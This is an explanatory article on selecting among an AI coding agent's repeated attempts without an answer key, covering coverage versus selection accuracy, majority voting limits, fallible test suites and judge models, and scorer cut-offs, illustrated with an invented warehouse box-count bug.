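# Choosing among an AI agent's attempts without an answer key: agreement, external checks and human review

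## What it means to choose among attempts without an answer key

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. The model issues an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model before its next action. A coding agent that receives a bug report might read a dozen files, change two of them, run the program to see what happens, and finish with a patch, meaning a set of edits to the code. An attempt is one complete run of this kind, with all its steps and its final output. (Research papers also say trajectory, rollout or trial.)

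Running the agent again on the same bug takes only computing power, and each further attempt makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. But the successful attempt still has to be identified. A researcher using a benchmark can do this with the answer key, but a company using the agent on its own code has no key, because it doesn't yet have the right patch.

Take a small invented case. A warehouse program works out how many boxes an order needs by dividing the number of items by ten, which is what fits in a box, and rounding down. An order of 25 items gets two boxes, and a customer complains that five items never arrived. Five attempts by the same agent produce five patches:

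| Attempt | What the patch does | Boxes for 25 items | Boxes for 20 items | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes the wording of the packing slip | 2 | 2 | No |
| 2 | Rounds the division up | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Adds one to the result | 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | Adds one, in a different file | 3 | 3 | No |
| 5 | Fills boxes one at a time and counts them | 3 | 2 | Yes |

Attempts 3 and 4 fix the reported problem but introduce a new one, because an order of 20 items now ships with an empty third box.

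### Why the same agent produces different patches

A language model writes in small units called tokens, drawing each one at random according to probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so in principle every run should be the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and found that scores still varied between runs at temperature 0. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers batch requests are enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

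A single different token can change the outcome of a run, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. Two of the runs, on a task from the web framework Django, matched for 93 tokens and then differed in a few words of phrasing. One run then searched a single file and inserted its new code where it broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, and its patch worked. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other sources of variation, including tool errors, the outside services an agent calls and the scoring rules.

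One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues ran solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of tasks, but all five succeeded on only 15.5%. On about 37% of tasks, then, the five attempts included both right and wrong patches, as with the box bug. Attempts also vary outside coding. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

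### Several attempts, or one longer attempt

Parallel scaling means using more computing power to make several independent attempts at one task. All five attempts at the box bug start from the same report, and none has access to the others' work. The alternative, sequential scaling, extends a single run. The agent behind attempt 3 would be told to keep checking, and might or might not find the empty box.

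With only one run, there is no other attempt to fall back on. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that a run that starts from a misconception can recover only by revising its work along the same path. Fresh attempts avoid this problem but have their own limit. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more computing power.

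Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured the trade-off between one long session and several fresh attempts on open-ended programming and research problems, with agents such as Codex and Claude Code running for up to 100 million tokens per session. They expressed progress in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. A long session at first gained faster than fresh attempts would have, but later gained more slowly. On a shape-packing puzzle with a fixed total of 100 million tokens, three parallel sessions beat one long session by 264 points, which means winning roughly four comparisons in five, and beat ten short sessions by 355. Picking the best session took no judgement in these experiments, though, because every submission received an automatic score, which the warehouse's five patches lack.

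### What a benchmark counts and what a user gets

SWE-bench Verified grades a patch by running the project's tests. A patch passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that worked before, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. Suppose the tests for the box bug cover both orders in the table. A researcher who counts a task as solved when any of five attempts passes will record the bug as solved. But the warehouse installs only one patch, and if that patch is attempt 3, the customer gets all 25 items and the next gets an empty box.

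Coverage, which papers write as pass@K, is the share of tasks on which at least one of K attempts is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) set out the usual way to estimate it from n attempts at a task, using the chance that K of them drawn at random include a correct one. If c of the n attempts are correct, that chance is 1 − C(n−c, K) / C(n, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to draw K things from n. With n = 5 and c = 2, the box bug has a pass@1 of 0.4, a pass@2 of 0.7 (three of the ten possible pairs contain no working patch) and a pass@4 of 1.

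Selection accuracy is the share of tasks on which the submitted output is correct. Over a hundred tasks just like the box bug, coverage with five attempts is 100%, while picking a patch at random gives a selection accuracy of 40%. The verification gap is coverage minus selection accuracy on the same attempts, which here is 60 points. Selection methods can also be compared by their share of headroom recovered, which is the fraction of the possible gain over a single attempt that each one achieves. A method that submitted a working patch on 70 of the hundred tasks would gain 30 of the possible 60 points, so its share would be one half.

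Real figures can be much better than that. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0%. Their selector, which makes further model calls to filter and compare the patches, picked a correct patch for 76.4%. It recovered 78% of the headroom, leaving a verification gap of 2.6 points.

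Sometimes better selection would barely improve the results. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) reports an experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, in which 87.5% of the sets of five answers contained the same answer five times. A perfect selector could have added about three points, or under one point with a weaker model. A small gap between a system's score and a perfect selector's therefore doesn't prove that the system chooses well, because its attempts may all make the same mistakes.

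### Where a choice can come from

An oracle is a source that always knows whether an output is correct. For the box bug, an oracle could be a table of the right box count for every possible order. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores outputs but may be wrong. Examples include a test suite, a trained scorer, a person, and a judge model, which is a language model instructed to score or compare outputs. Deployed systems have verifiers, and they draw on four sources to choose among attempts.

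Choosing by agreement among the attempts takes the fewest resources. A majority vote submits the answer that the most attempts agree on, even if that is under half of them. It works directly when answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or option letters. No two of the five patches share the same text, so a literal vote on them has no winner. One could instead run all five on sample orders and group them by what they do. Attempts 2 and 5 then agree, as do attempts 3 and 4, so the vote is tied. A sixth attempt that added one would make the wrong patch win.

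The model that made the attempts can also judge them, by scoring each patch or comparing them in pairs. This and agreement are the two forms of self-selection, which means choosing with only the attempts and the model that made them. Whatever made adding one look like a fix during the attempt may make it look like a fix again on review. The record of an attempt can also be misleading. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

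An outside check adds information that the attempts lack. The customer's complaint suggests a simple test, that an order of 25 items gets three boxes. This test rejects attempt 1 and accepts the other four. It accepts two of the three wrong patches, so its false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, is two thirds. Picking at random among the accepted patches is right half the time, and a thousand more attempts in the same proportions wouldn't change that. This limit is the precision ceiling, the highest selection accuracy a fallible verifier allows however many attempts the agent makes. If someone thought to add the 20-item order to the test, the ceiling would rise to 100% for these five patches.

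Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that some such information is necessary in at least one kind of case. They construct a task with M possible actions, all good except one, where the agent draws actions at random and the bad one is not identified. The draws look exactly the same whichever action is bad, so drawing more never helps a selector avoid it. This task is artificial. Real attempts come with reasoning that a model can inspect, and right answers may turn up more often than any particular wrong one. Self-selection relies entirely on these two features, and experiments are needed to show how much they help.

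Finally, a person can choose. Someone who has packed boxes would probably notice the empty one if they happened to look at an order of 20. In Anthropic's comparison of ways to grade agents, human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. Checks written in code are fast and cheap, but they can reject a valid solution that takes an unexpected form. Judge models can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary and need calibrating against human judgment.

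### From trained verifiers to the present claim

The practice of producing many solutions and keeping one began in its current form with school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. To train a second model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones, they sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each by whether it reached the correct final answer. On a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved accuracy about as much as using a model thirty times larger. With their smaller model, accuracy rose as the number of solutions increased to about 400, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

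Five months later, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) dropped the verifier and took a majority vote in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Papers often call the method self-consistency, after that title. With 40 sampled solutions per problem, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its own solution, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, no improvement, because those probabilities were about equal.

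Both methods raised accuracy, but neither paper set out to measure how much more accuracy better selection could add. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this by sampling up to 10,000 solutions per problem. On GSM8K and the harder problem set MATH, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) eventually passed 95%, while majority voting and reward models (trained scorers, in the line of Cobbe and colleagues) levelled off near 100 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

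Voting fails when right answers are rare. If one solution in a hundred is right, drawing more makes it almost certain that at least one is right, but doesn't make the right answer the most common. The reward model's failure was more avoidable. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the solutions that had reached the right answer on GSM8K and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, so a better verifier could have used the reasoning to help identify right answers.

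Their answer keys were not perfect either. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug reports, 11.3% of problems had tests whose results could differ for the same patch. In GSM8K, the key had a wrong answer for the one problem that the larger Llama model never "solved" in 10,000 tries.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reexamined the same MATH samples and reports that majority voting stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. On average, the model solved a problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage after ten tries if all problems were equally hard. The real figure was 61%, and coverage took many more samples to reach 98%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Extra samples mostly add rare correct answers on such problems, and a majority vote will miss them. These results come from a small 2024 model writing single answers to math problems, so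 the 55-point gap does not establish that an agent that can run code would have a similar one.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, studied this question in agents, using tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They concluded that without external oracles or human feedback, parallel scaling alone is not enough, and that the agent must also be able to evaluate its own attempts and commit to the best one.

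On a narrow reading that is true by definition, because five patches are not a fix without a way to choose among them. The stronger reading is that self-selection, which is always available to an agent, leaves much of the coverage unused. That could be true for patches but not arithmetic, or for one generation of models but not the next. The wording also leaves out imperfect checks. A warehouse with no oracle and nobody free to review code may still have a test suite, a compiler and access to a second company's model. All of these can be wrong, and whether they are good enough depends on which wrong patches they accept.

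## Theory of choosing by agreement alone

If an agent has probability p of getting a task right on each of N independent attempts, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. It approaches 100% as N grows for any p above zero, however small.

The result of a majority vote also depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Consider a question that a model answers correctly with probability 0.30. It gives one particular wrong answer, perhaps from a common slip, with probability 0.40. The other 0.30 covers so many different answers that each is rare. If a coin toss settles ties, the results are:

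| Attempts | Coverage | Vote returns the right answer | Vote returns the common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% | 65% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 11% | 89% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

With ten attempts, the vote is slightly more accurate than a single attempt, since the rare answers almost never win. Adding more attempts beyond that makes the vote less accurate. The wrong answer's expected lead is a tenth of the number of attempts, while random variation in the lead grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 attempts, the expected lead is ten votes and the typical variation is about eight. After 1,000 attempts, the expected lead is 100 votes and the typical variation is about 26.

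Voting can fail even when a wrong answer is only slightly more likely than the right one. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, describe a model that gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. The accuracy of the vote falls towards zero as the number of attempts grows.

### The modal ceiling

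Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use the law of large numbers to show that a majority vote settles on the mode, the answer the model is most likely to give, as attempts accumulate. On a single task, the vote's accuracy therefore approaches 1 or 0, depending on whether that answer is correct. Over a benchmark, it approaches the share of tasks on which the mode is correct. They call this share the modal ceiling, and extra attempts don't raise it.

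*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) bounds how fast voting converges to the mode, the model's most probable answer. If the model has A possible answers and the mode's probability exceeds the runner-up's by γ, then N votes return something other than the mode with probability at most (A − 1)e^(−Nγ²/2). The bound is the same whether the mode is right or wrong.

A right answer can win with less than half the votes, so the ceiling on voting's accuracy can be well above the share of tasks that a model usually gets right. Bay and Yearick measured this using attempts that Hugging Face had released. The small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems from MATH. It was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%, because on many others the wrong attempts were scattered across different answers.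 The vote's accuracy had levelled off by about 64 attempts. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time and coverage was 88%, so voting recovered roughly 30% of the headroom between them.

They also analysed the 10,000-sample logs that Brown and colleagues had released. On GSM8K, the vote's accuracy levelled off at 87% for the smaller Llama-3 model and 97% for the larger, with coverage at almost 100% for both. They didn't score voting on MATH in these logs, because their program for extracting numbers couldn't read answers written as expressions. Li and Li (2026) scored it in *From Discovery to Decision* and found that going from 16 samples to 1,024 raised the larger model's coverage from 80.0% to 95.2%, while the vote's accuracy stayed near 60%. The sizes of these gaps, too, may not carry over to current agents, but the ceiling on voting applies to any model whose attempts are independent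 draws.

Voting can have very different accuracy ceilings for two models that are equally accurate on a single attempt. Li and Li calculate what happens when a model is right with probability 0.30, gives no usable answer with probability 0.10 and gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.60. A vote among 16 attempts is then right 7.4% of the time. If the 0.60 is instead divided equally among 32 wrong answers, the vote is right 88.7% of the time, although coverage is the same.

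This suggests trying to make a model's errors more varied. Li and Li shuffled the input separately for each attempt at a task of sorting 16 words. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B's vote rose from 57.4% to 78.5%, while the accuracy of a single attempt hardly changed. But on 768 held-out questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the same method gained only 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

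Voting can raise a model's average accuracy on a benchmark while lowering its accuracy on most of the problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports results for two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other, yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, so the gains must have been larger on average than the losses. Voting still makes sense for someone who cares only about average accuracy, but it is riskier for someone with a single hard problem, since accuracy on the worst-affected problem fell by 47 points.

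### A separate ceiling on measuring accuracy

Bay and Yearick's other limit, the correlation ceiling, comes from survey research and applies to estimating a model's accuracy. A pollster learns less about a town from five people in one household than from five people in different households, because members of a household tend to resemble one another. Attempts at the same task also resemble one another, since an easy task produces mostly successes and a hard one mostly failures.

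Let ρ be the correlation between the correctness of two attempts at the same task. For estimating average accuracy, n attempts per task are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent attempts. This effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand attempts per task are equivalent to just under ten independent attempts.

In the logs from Brown and colleagues, Bay and Yearick estimate the correlation ρ at 0.41 to 0.61, depending on the model and benchmark. At that level, ten thousand attempts per problem give about as much information as two independent ones. Almost all of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems. When they compared five separate sessions on the MATH problems, the correlation left within a single problem was about 0.0007. Adding tasks therefore does more to make a benchmark score precise than adding attempts.

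The correlation ρ does not limit voting. Suppose a model always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and solves each of the others 30% of the time. Then ρ is 0.54, so any number of attempts per task gives less information about accuracy than two independent attempts would. If the wrong answers on the harder half vary widely, the correct answer wins the vote with 30%, and the modal ceiling is 100%. If the model instead gives one particular wrong answer to each of those tasks 40% of the time, the ceiling is 50%. The correlation is the same in both cases because it depends only on how often the model is right on each task.

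Uneven difficulty does slow the growth of coverage, as in the MATH samples that Iyengar reexamined. Bay and Yearick prove that when tasks vary in difficulty, coverage is always lower than the average success rate would predict. When many tasks have success rates close to zero, the share left unsolved can fall as slowly as a power of N. If it falls as one over the square root of N, halving it takes four times as many attempts, however many the agent has already made.

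### How many votes a narrow lead needs

Voting eventually selects the correct answer if that answer is the most likely one, but it may need a great many attempts. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines Δ as the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. When Δ is positive, voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while best-of-n, which scores every sample and returns the one with the highest score, needs on the order of 1/Δ.

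Best-of-n needs fewer samples than voting because the right answer only has to appear once. Each sample is right with probability at least Δ, so about 1/Δ samples are enough. For voting to work, the right answer must get more votes than any other. After n samples its expected lead is nΔ, with random variation of around √n, so the lead outgrows the variation only when n is larger than about 1/Δ². With Δ = 0.01, that is about 100 samples for best-of-n and 10,000 for voting.

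The comparison favors best-of-n because the theorem assumes a perfect scorer, one that gives its highest score only to the correct answer. With such a scorer, even 1/Δ often overstates the samples needed. A model that is right 45% of the time and gives one wrong answer 44% of the time also has a Δ of 0.01, but five samples would include a right answer about 95% of the time. In the example at the start of this section, where Δ is −0.10 and voting is hopeless, a perfect scorer would succeed 97% of the time with ten attempts. The advantage thus comes from the information in the score, which raises the question of whether the attempts themselves contain such information.

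### Attempts that carry no information about which is right

An agent's attempts may contain no information about which of them is correct. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a task in which all actions but one are good. The smallest version has two actions, A and B, and the agent picks each half the time, whichever one is good. After ten attempts, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is good) is 99.9%. But the attempts are a random string of As and Bs with the same distribution whichever action is good.

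Suppose a selector compares A with B and has the same evidence whether A or B is good. Its probability of choosing A is then the same in both cases. To beat chance in both, that probability would have to be above one half when A is good and below one half when B is good, which is impossible.

The proof also rules out a critic that sometimes rejects a bad action and never rejects a good one. If one of a hundred actions is bad, action 3 is good in every version of the task except one. The critic has no evidence about which version it faces, so it must never reject action 3 if it is to avoid rejecting it when it is good. The same applies to every other action, so the critic can never reject the bad one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues conclude that coverage does not imply identifiability, meaning that a good output can be present without any evidence that distinguishes it from the bad ones.

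A similar result exists for human crowds. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Taking voters' confidence into account doesn't reliably fix this. The paper constructs two yes-or-no questions on which two thirds of ideal voters say yes with confidence 2/3, and one third say no with confidence 5/6. The right answer is no to one question and yes to the other. A rule that uses only votes and confidences gives both questions the same answer, so it must get one wrong.

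Their solution was to also ask each person to predict how others would vote, then choose the answer that got more votes than predicted. People who knew about Harrisburg tended to expect to be outnumbered, so "no" did better than predicted. Across 490 items, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applied the rule to language models and found it no better than majority voting. One explanation it offers is that a majority of models is misled less often than a human crowd, so there is less to correct.

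### Where the argument stops

These proofs apply to selectors that have only limited information. A real agent's attempt usually contains more than a letter or a vote, and the task description can rule out some answers. In the word-sorting task, a correct answer must contain exactly the words in the input. Li and Li discarded answers that failed this test, which required no answer key or further model calls. On 384 new inputs, this raised the vote's accuracy from 74.2% to 92.2%, correcting 69 results without making any correct result wrong.

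Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that any checker can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one. The extra work of producing an answer is therefore the work of searching for it. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether such searches can always be avoided. An agent that makes many attempts and then checks them is doing this kind of search.

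Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve its answers by checking them itself. This adds no information, but the model may already contain information that is hard to extract. Calculating the probability that a model gives to a particular response is easy, while finding its most probable response can be computationally infeasible. The researchers sampled 50 responses and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely token at each step.

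*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found more direct evidence of unused knowledge. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models, and trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from each model's internal activations. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any score based on the model's output probabilities. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 samples, so the obstacle was coverage rather than selection. But the method isn't pure self-selection, because training the classifier required other questions with known answers.

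Models also seem to learn to recognise facts before they can produce them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could confirm the right answer before they could give it unprompted. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed the same pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. But when the researchers changed a fact and continued training, the open models gave the new answer while still accepting the old one as correct. A model that accepts both answers can't choose between them by checking each one.

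Chen and colleagues prove that a model can reliably choose a right answer from its own attempts even if it is only slightly better than chance at comparing them. In their method, the model generates N solutions and runs a knockout tournament among them, comparing each matched pair K times and advancing the solution it prefers more often. If it generates a right solution with probability p and prefers any right solution to any wrong one with probability q above one half, the chance that the winner is wrong is at most (1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉e^(−2K(q − 0.5)²), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

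The question at the start of the section has p = 0.30. If q is 0.60, a tournament with 16 attempts and 250 comparisons per pair fails at most about 3% of the time. It takes 3,766 model calls, and a vote among 3,766 attempts would almost certainly return the wrong answer.

The weak point is the condition on q, which must hold for every pair of a right and a wrong solution. If the error behind the popular wrong answer also makes that answer look better than a right one, q may be 0.45 for that pair. Repeating the comparison then makes the wrong choice more certain, just as extra votes do. Chen and colleagues also analyse a league in which each solution's average win rate decides the result. This method can still choose a right solution when the model consistently misjudges some pairs, provided a right solution has the highest average. Whether models meet either condition on real tasks can't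 be determined from theory.

### Outputs that have no natural vote

The discussion of voting so far assumes that two attempts can give the same answer. Li and Li's theory includes this assumption as a fixed rule that turns each response into one of a finite set of answers. The rule is trivial for multiple-choice questions, but even in mathematics it takes some work, since a program has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal.

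Patches need a much less obvious grouping rule. If the warehouse's patches are grouped by what they do, the result depends on the sample orders. With only the order of 25 items, patches 2 to 5 all give three boxes and form one group, even though half of them are wrong. Adding the order of 20 splits them into two pairs. This takes less work than writing a test because nobody has to know the right number of boxes, but somebody still has to think of an order on which the right and wrong patches behave differently.

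Two reports might make the same recommendation but use different figures. Grouping reports by recommendation treats these two as agreeing even if one set of figures is wrong, while requiring every detail to match would probably put each report in its own group. Voting on each part separately could produce a report that matches none of the attempts, with a conclusion that doesn't follow from its figures. A model could instead judge which reports are equivalent, but its mistakes would then affect the vote.

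Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that even when a finished output is easy to check, the steps towards it may not be. This matters for methods that vote on or check each step in a sequence of actions. Their example is a logic circuit with many switches. Testing whether a complete setting turns the circuit on is quick, but deciding whether a partial setting can still be completed successfully can be as hard as solving the whole problem.

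Comparing the sequences' final results is often more practical. Two runs of a flight-booking agent count as agreeing if they leave the same reservation in the database, even if they searched in a different order. Each run then needs its own copy of the booking system, because five runs on the real one could leave the customer with five reservations.

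## Theory of choosing with a check that makes mistakes

A test suite or a judge model can supply information that the attempts lack, but it usually accepts some wrong outputs. How much this matters depends on three rates: the chance p that an attempt is correct, the true positive rate τ (the share of correct outputs that the check accepts), and the false positive rate f (the share of wrong outputs that it accepts).

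The chance that an attempt is correct and passes the check is a = τp. The chance that it passes at all, rightly or wrongly, is s = a + f(1 − p). Among N attempts, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an output picked at random from those that pass is correct with probability a/s. Iyengar multiplies the two:

selection accuracy = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so accuracy approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. For the box bug, with the customer's order of 25 items as the only test, p is 0.4, τ is 1 and f is 2/3. This gives an a of 0.4, an s of 0.8 and a ceiling of one half, as before.

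The formula assumes that attempts are independent once the task is fixed, that the system picks at random among the attempts that pass the check, and that submitting nothing counts as a failure. Near-duplicate attempts violate the first assumption. Because the pick is random, the system can stop at the first attempt that passes, since waiting for others wouldn't improve its odds. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same accuracy.

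With τ = 0.9, the formula gives:

| Success rate p | False positive rate f | Coverage, 50 attempts | Selection accuracy, 10 attempts | Selection accuracy, 50 attempts | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | over 99.99% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 30% | 2% | over 99.99% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| 5% | 20% | 92% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 5% | 2% | 92% | 34% | 68% | 70% |

In the third row, 50 attempts almost always include a correct output, yet the system submits a wrong one about four times in five.

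The reason is easier to see with odds. The odds that an accepted output is correct are the odds for a single attempt, p/(1 − p), multiplied by τ/f. A check with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2 multiplies the odds by 4.5. When p is 30%, this raises the odds from 3:7 to 13.5:7, a probability of 66%. When p is 5%, it raises them from 1:19 to 4.5:19, a probability of only 19%. With the same τ, a ceiling of 95% requires a false positive rate of at most about 2% when p is 30%, and about 0.25% when p is 5%.

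A check therefore matters most on hard tasks, where it also fails most easily. Cutting the false positive rate f from 20% to 2% raises the ceiling by 2 points on a task the model solves 90% of the time, by 29 points on one it solves 30% of the time, and by 51 points on one it solves 5% of the time. Most attempts at a hard task are wrong, so even a fairly low false positive rate can let through more wrong outputs than right ones.

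Rejecting correct outputs is often less harmful than accepting wrong ones. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any τ above zero, and a low τ only means the agent needs more attempts. If f is above zero, halving τ lowers the ceiling as much as doubling f does.

A trial with few attempts can fail to show the ceiling on selection accuracy. With p = 0.05 and f = 0.02, selection accuracy after five attempts is 19.8%, compared with 20.6% for a check that never accepted a wrong output. After 50 attempts, the two accuracies are 68% and 90%. Iyengar proves that the gap between them is never more than N times the average false positive rate, so with only a few attempts almost any strict check looks perfect.

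### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) introduced the idea of this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Most studies of best-of-N had assumed an accurate verifier, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. Stroebl and colleagues instead checked programs with the ordinary tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They then used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which of the accepted programs were correct.

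One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program written by the model CodeGen-6B returned them but also rounded each one down to a whole number. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, and failed the extended ones.

Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. That share is the precision ceiling, so these models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy however many programs they generated. Poor tests on some exercises caused most of the problem. On 70 of 150 exercises from HumanEval and 128 of 321 from MBPP, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

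Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for a wrong one that passed the tests, and treated computing power as free. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the experiment.

This result depends on tasks varying in difficulty. On any single task, every accepted output has the same chance of being correct, and with a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, submitting is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 80%. If all tasks were equally hard, the best number of attempts would therefore be either zero or unlimited. But when difficulty varies, each rejection is evidence that the task is hard.

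Their model of this uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeds in 87% of attempts at easy exercises and 13% of attempts at the others. Easy exercises make up 58% of the total. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. One rejection therefore raises the chance that the exercise is hard from 42% to 83%. A second attempt then has a 26% chance of producing a correct program that is accepted and a 19% chance of producing a wrong one that is accepted. For a third attempt, after another rejection, the figures are 15% and 21%. If an accepted wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should give up after two rejections. When the harm was ten times as great, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every language model.

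Iyengar repeated the comparison between models and found what looks like the opposite pattern, in which stronger models have higher false positive rates. On HumanEval, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and false positive rate was 0.97.

The two findings are compatible because they use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues mostly measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that passed. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with f at 1.5%, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with f at 31%. If the tests accept every correct program, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it makes far fewer mistakes,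 even though those mistakes may be subtler and harder to catch.

For checks that give scores, Iyengar found that the problem lay in the cut-off. He compared two Llama models' wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. With a fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When he reset the cut-off for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of 19 did, which is what chance would give. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no cut-off to reset. With either kind of check, a false positive rate measured on one model's outputs may not hold for that model's successor.

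### What counts at the top of the score range

A system with a scorer can submit the output with the highest score instead of picking at random among acceptable ones. As the number of attempts grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range. Iyengar proves that selection accuracy then approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the very highest scores, so how well the scorer separates right from wrong at lower scores stops mattering.

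Consider an invented scorer for a task that a model solves 30% of the time:

| Score | Share of correct outputs | Share of wrong outputs | Chance that an output with this score is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| 9 | 88% | 8% | 82.5% |
| 8 or lower | 10% | 90% | 4.5% |

This scorer is good overall, because it gives a score of 9 or 10 to 90% of correct outputs and only 10% of wrong ones. With nine attempts, the top-scored output is correct 72% of the time. With 100 attempts, that falls to 37%, and with more attempts it approaches 30%, which is no better than a single attempt. Picking at random among outputs that score at least 9 would do better, giving a correct output up to 79% of the time.

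If a score of 10 were the most reliable, taking the top score would usually work best. In Iyengar's data, it works better than the alternatives in some cases and worse in others. For patches on SWE-bench Verified, taking the top score beat every fixed cut-off he tried once there were two or more attempts. Selecting answers with Weaver, a score that combines many judges and reward models, gave correct answers on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On the science questions of GPQA, Weaver's accuracy was only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge verdict.

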